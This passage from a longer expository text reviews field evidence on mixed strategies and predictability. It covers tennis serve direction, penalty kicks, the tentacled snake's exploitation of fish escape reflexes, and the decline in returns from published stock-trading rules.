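Walker and Wooders used ten matches between leading male players, eight of them tournament finals, with 3,026 first serves to the left or right. They analysed each player's serves from each side of the court separately, which gave 40 series. They also applied both tests to a 1987 experiment by Barry O'Neill, in which 50 people played a card game in pairs for a nickel a round. The table shows how many series failed each test at the 5% level. Ideal play would fail about one time in 20. The last row comes from a study of penalty kicks in football.

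| Series | Failures expected by luck | Failed equal success | Failed independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 card players | 2.5 | 10 | 15 |
| 40 series of tennis serves | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| 42 penalty takers and goalkeepers | 2.1 | 3 | 2 |

The tennis players did far better than the card players, but they still switched sides too often. Across all 40 series, luck alone would produce such a large departure from independence about one time in 1,000.

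The choice of matches may have made the players look better than they were. Walker and Wooders wanted long matches for the extra data, and they acknowledged that a match may run long partly because both players are using good odds.

Gauriot, Page and Wooders (2023), in *Expertise, gender, and equilibrium play*, avoided this problem by using every professional match that the ball-tracking system Hawk-Eye recorded between March 2005 and March 2009. After cleaning, they had 465,262 serves from 3,172 matches. Leading players still appeared more often because the system was mostly on the main courts.

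Men passed the first test even with this much data. It rejected equal success in 5.06% of their first-serve series, almost exactly the 5% expected by chance. The test for all series together includes a random element, so Gauriot and colleagues repeated it 10,000 times on the same data. It rejected equal success in only one repetition for men's first serves, but in 45% of repetitions for women's.

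In women's matches, servers won about equally often on both sides when the receiver ranked 17th or better, the median in the data, but clearly not when the receiver ranked lower. Gauriot and colleagues suggest that men who receive badly seldom reach this level because men's first serves average 160 km/h, compared with 135 km/h for women's, so a bad guess hurts the receiver more.

Both men and women failed the second test. The average correlation between successive first serves was −0.086 for men and −0.150 for women, where zero means no link and −1 means strict alternation. For a player who serves equally often to each side, these correlations imply switching sides about 54% of the time for men and 57.5% for women. Higher-ranked men switched less predictably than lower-ranked men, but rank made no clear difference among women.

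The habit of switching loses a server few points. In Walker and Wooders's example, a server chooses his serves in the best overall proportions but has the average male player's tendency to switch. A receiver who knew this and leaned toward the likelier side would cut the server's share of points from 65% to about 64%. A single match would hardly give the receiver enough serves to detect so weak a habit.

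Switching may not be a mistake. If receivers return a serve better when it goes to the same place as the last one, a server gains by changing sides, and that gain could outweigh the disadvantage of being slightly easier to predict.

Some researchers have found larger errors among professionals. In *Disequilibrium Play in Tennis*, Anderson, Rosen and colleagues treat a serve at the receiver's body as a third option and reject the claim that all directions succeed equally often. Kovash and Levitt (2009) found in *Professionals Do Not Play Minimax* that baseball pitchers threw too many fastballs and that American football teams passed too rarely. High stakes and long experience bring people much closer to the best odds than the card players did, but they don't guarantee perfect play.

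### Penalty kicks

A penalty kick is a simpler contest, and a recording shows what both players chose. Palacios-Huerta (2003), in *Professionals play minimax*, collected 1,417 penalties from professional matches between 1995 and 2000, mostly in Italy, Spain and England. Kickers have a natural side, which for a right-footed player is the goalkeeper's right. The table shows how often kickers scored.

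| | Goalkeeper chooses the kicker's weaker side | Goalkeeper chooses the kicker's natural side |
|---|---|---|
| Kicker aims at his weaker side | 58% | 95% |
| Kicker aims at his natural side | 93% | 70% |

At these scoring rates, the kicker should aim at his weaker side 38.5% of the time, and the goalkeeper should choose that side 42.0% of the time. The actual figures were 40.0% and 42.3%.

Palacios-Huerta then tested the 22 kickers and 20 goalkeepers who had each taken or faced at least 30 penalties. As a group they passed both tests, and he concluded that professionals can randomize perfectly.

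That conclusion is too strong for the amount of data on each player. One kicker scored with 58% of his shots on one side and 85% on the other, and across 40 penalties the test couldn't distinguish this from luck. Gauriot and colleagues add that a kicker usually faces a different goalkeeper each time, so his penalties don't repeat exactly the same contest. The long gaps between penalties might also make it easier to avoid a pattern, although Palacios-Huerta found no pattern in shootouts either, where the kicks come in quick succession.

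The goalkeepers had a good chance to learn the kickers' odds, because television showed almost every penalty and professionals kept written records of their opponents' choices. But the goalkeepers don't seem to have predicted individual kicks. The ball reaches the goal in about 0.3 seconds, so a goalkeeper has to commit at about the moment of the kick. Palacios-Huerta found no player whose choice was significantly related, at the 5% level, to his opponent's current choice.

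If a goalkeeper could foresee every kick, the kicker's best plan would be to always aim at his own natural side. He would score 70% of the time, compared with about 80% when the goalkeeper can't foresee his kicks. Like the man with the better cellar, he can do fairly well even when he is predictable.

### The tentacled snake

A fish fleeing a predator relies on speed more than on choice. When it senses a sudden disturbance in the water, it bends into a C shape and darts away. This escape, called a C-start, begins within six or seven thousandths of a second, according to Scientific American's *Natural-Born Killer*.

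*Tentacled snakes turn C-starts to their advantage and predict future prey behavior* (Catania, 2009) describes how the direction of the fish's turn depends on which of two giant nerve cells in its brainstem fires first. A disturbance usually excites the cell on the side it comes from, which contracts the muscles on the other side of the body and turns the fish away. The same signal blocks the opposite turn, so the fish can't change direction once it has started turning.

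The tentacled snake of Southeast Asia feeds only on fish and exploits their escape reflex. It waits underwater with its head and upper body in a J shape until a fish swims into the bend. Just before striking, it moves a part of its body on the opposite side of the fish from its head. The fish flees from the movement towards the snake's mouth.

Catania filmed 120 trials with four snakes. In 78% of them, the fish turned towards the snake's head, according to Vanderbilt University's *Water snake with a unique angle* (2009). Many swam straight into its jaws. The trials aren't fully independent because they used only four snakes, and the 78% figure doesn't measure what share of fish the snakes catch in the wild.

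The snake also predicts where the fish will go. It begins its strike before the fish moves and aims where a C-start would bring the fish's head. National Geographic's *The tentacled snake turns a fish's defence into a death march* reports that the snakes missed only in the few cases where the fish departed from its usual escape, either by making no C-start or by turning the other way.

Catania next asked, in *Born Knowing*, whether snakes learn to do this. *Behavioral pieces of neuroethological puzzles* describes his tests on newborn snakes that had never met a fish. A thin transparent sheet kept the snakes from touching the fish but let through the pressure wave from the snakes' body movement. The snakes still struck where the fish's head was about to be. When Catania replaced the sheet with glass, which blocked the wave, the fish no longer fled, but the snakes still aimed where its head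 would have been if it had fled. They were therefore relying on an inborn prediction rather than following the fish's movement.

The snake needs to know very little about the individual fish, because it creates the disturbance that triggers the escape. Death could steer the defiant man similarly, by making a false announcement.

A fish that turned left or right at random would often escape the snake. Catania argues in *Evolution of Brains and Behavior for Optimal Foraging* (2013) that evolution has kept the reflex anyway because the snakes are "rare enemies". Most predators cause a disturbance on the side they attack from, and the reflex works against them.

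Suppose the reflex saves a fish from 90% of ordinary attacks but only 20% of attacks by snakes, while turning at random would save it from 60% of either. If *s* is the share of attacks that come from snakes, the reflex is better when

0.9(1 − *s*) + 0.2*s* > 0.6

which is true whenever *s* is below about 43%. If one attack in 100 comes from a snake, a fish with the reflex survives 89% of attacks and a fish that turns at random survives 60%.

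A fish might do better still by checking for a snake before turning, but checking takes time. If this delay cut its survival in ordinary attacks from 90% to 89% and raised its survival against snakes from 20% to 90%, checking would raise its overall survival only if snakes made more than 1.4% of attacks. The snake's rarity therefore protects its trick, since fish would face more pressure to change if many predators used it.

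### Published trading rules

In the stock market, rivals can ruin a plan without forecasting what any particular person will do. For example, investors might follow a rule of buying shares that have recently risen and selling those that have fallen. If enough of them do, they push up the prices of the shares they buy and push down the prices of those they sell, which leaves less profit for everyone who trades later.

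McLean and Pontiff (2016), in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, studied 97 company characteristics that earlier researchers had found to predict stock returns. They compared how much investors could have earned from each one in three periods: the period the original researchers had studied, the time between the end of that period and publication, and the time after publication.

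Returns were 26% lower between the end of the original data and publication than in the original data, and 58% lower after publication. A rule that had earned 10% a year would therefore earn 7.4%, then 4.2%.

The first fall estimates statistical bias. If researchers test 1,000 worthless rules at the 5% level, about 50 will look successful by luck, and journals are likely to print those. Even a sound rule is more likely to be published if luck has exaggerated its returns. This luck doesn't carry over to new data, so returns tend to fall even if nobody has read the article. McLean and Pontiff treat 26% as an upper limit on the bias, because some traders may have learned of a rule before publication.

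They attribute the remaining 32 percentage points to investors who learned from the published research. That is a 43% fall from what the rules still earned just before publication. Other evidence suggests that investors were copying the rules. The most profitable rules lost the most after publication, while returns held up better in shares that were risky or difficult to trade.

The main difficulty is isolating the effect of publication, because trading also became cheaper and faster over time, and investors could have discovered the same rules for themselves. Jacobs and Müller (2020), in *Anomalies across the globe*, examined 241 rules in 39 stock markets and found a reliable decline in profits after publication only in the United States. Investors everywhere could read the articles, so publication alone can't be enough to remove the profits. Jacobs and Müller suggest that barriers to trading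 protected profits elsewhere.

Chen, Lopez-Lira and Zimmermann raise a more serious doubt in *Does Peer-Reviewed Research Help Predict Stock Returns?*, first circulated in 2022. They searched 29,000 accounting ratios for ones that had predicted returns in the past, without asking whether there was a good reason for the link. About half of these ratios' predictive power survived in later data, much the same as for rules from published research. Publication may therefore explain less of the decline than McLean and Pontiff thought.

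But luck doesn't seem to explain most of the decline after publication either. In *Publication Bias and the Cross-Section of Stock Returns* (2020), Chen and Zimmermann estimated that correcting for publication bias lowers the original returns by only about 12%. The decline is real, but it's still uncertain how much of it comes from readers.

Investors who copy a trading rule are more like the crowd at El Farol than like Death. They compete for the same limited profit, so keeping the rule secret protects its owner even if nobody is trying to predict his trades. Tossing a coin to decide when to use the rule wouldn't restore the profit that others had already taken. The decline in profits from published trading rules is therefore evidence about the cost of sharing a plan with rivals, but not about escaping a predictor that reads it.

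The other field studies do concern predictors. A goalkeeper who has studied a kicker's record may know how often the kicker shoots each way but still has to guess the next shot. The tentacled snake hunts fish whose escape usually has no random element, so it can aim where a fish will go before the fish moves.
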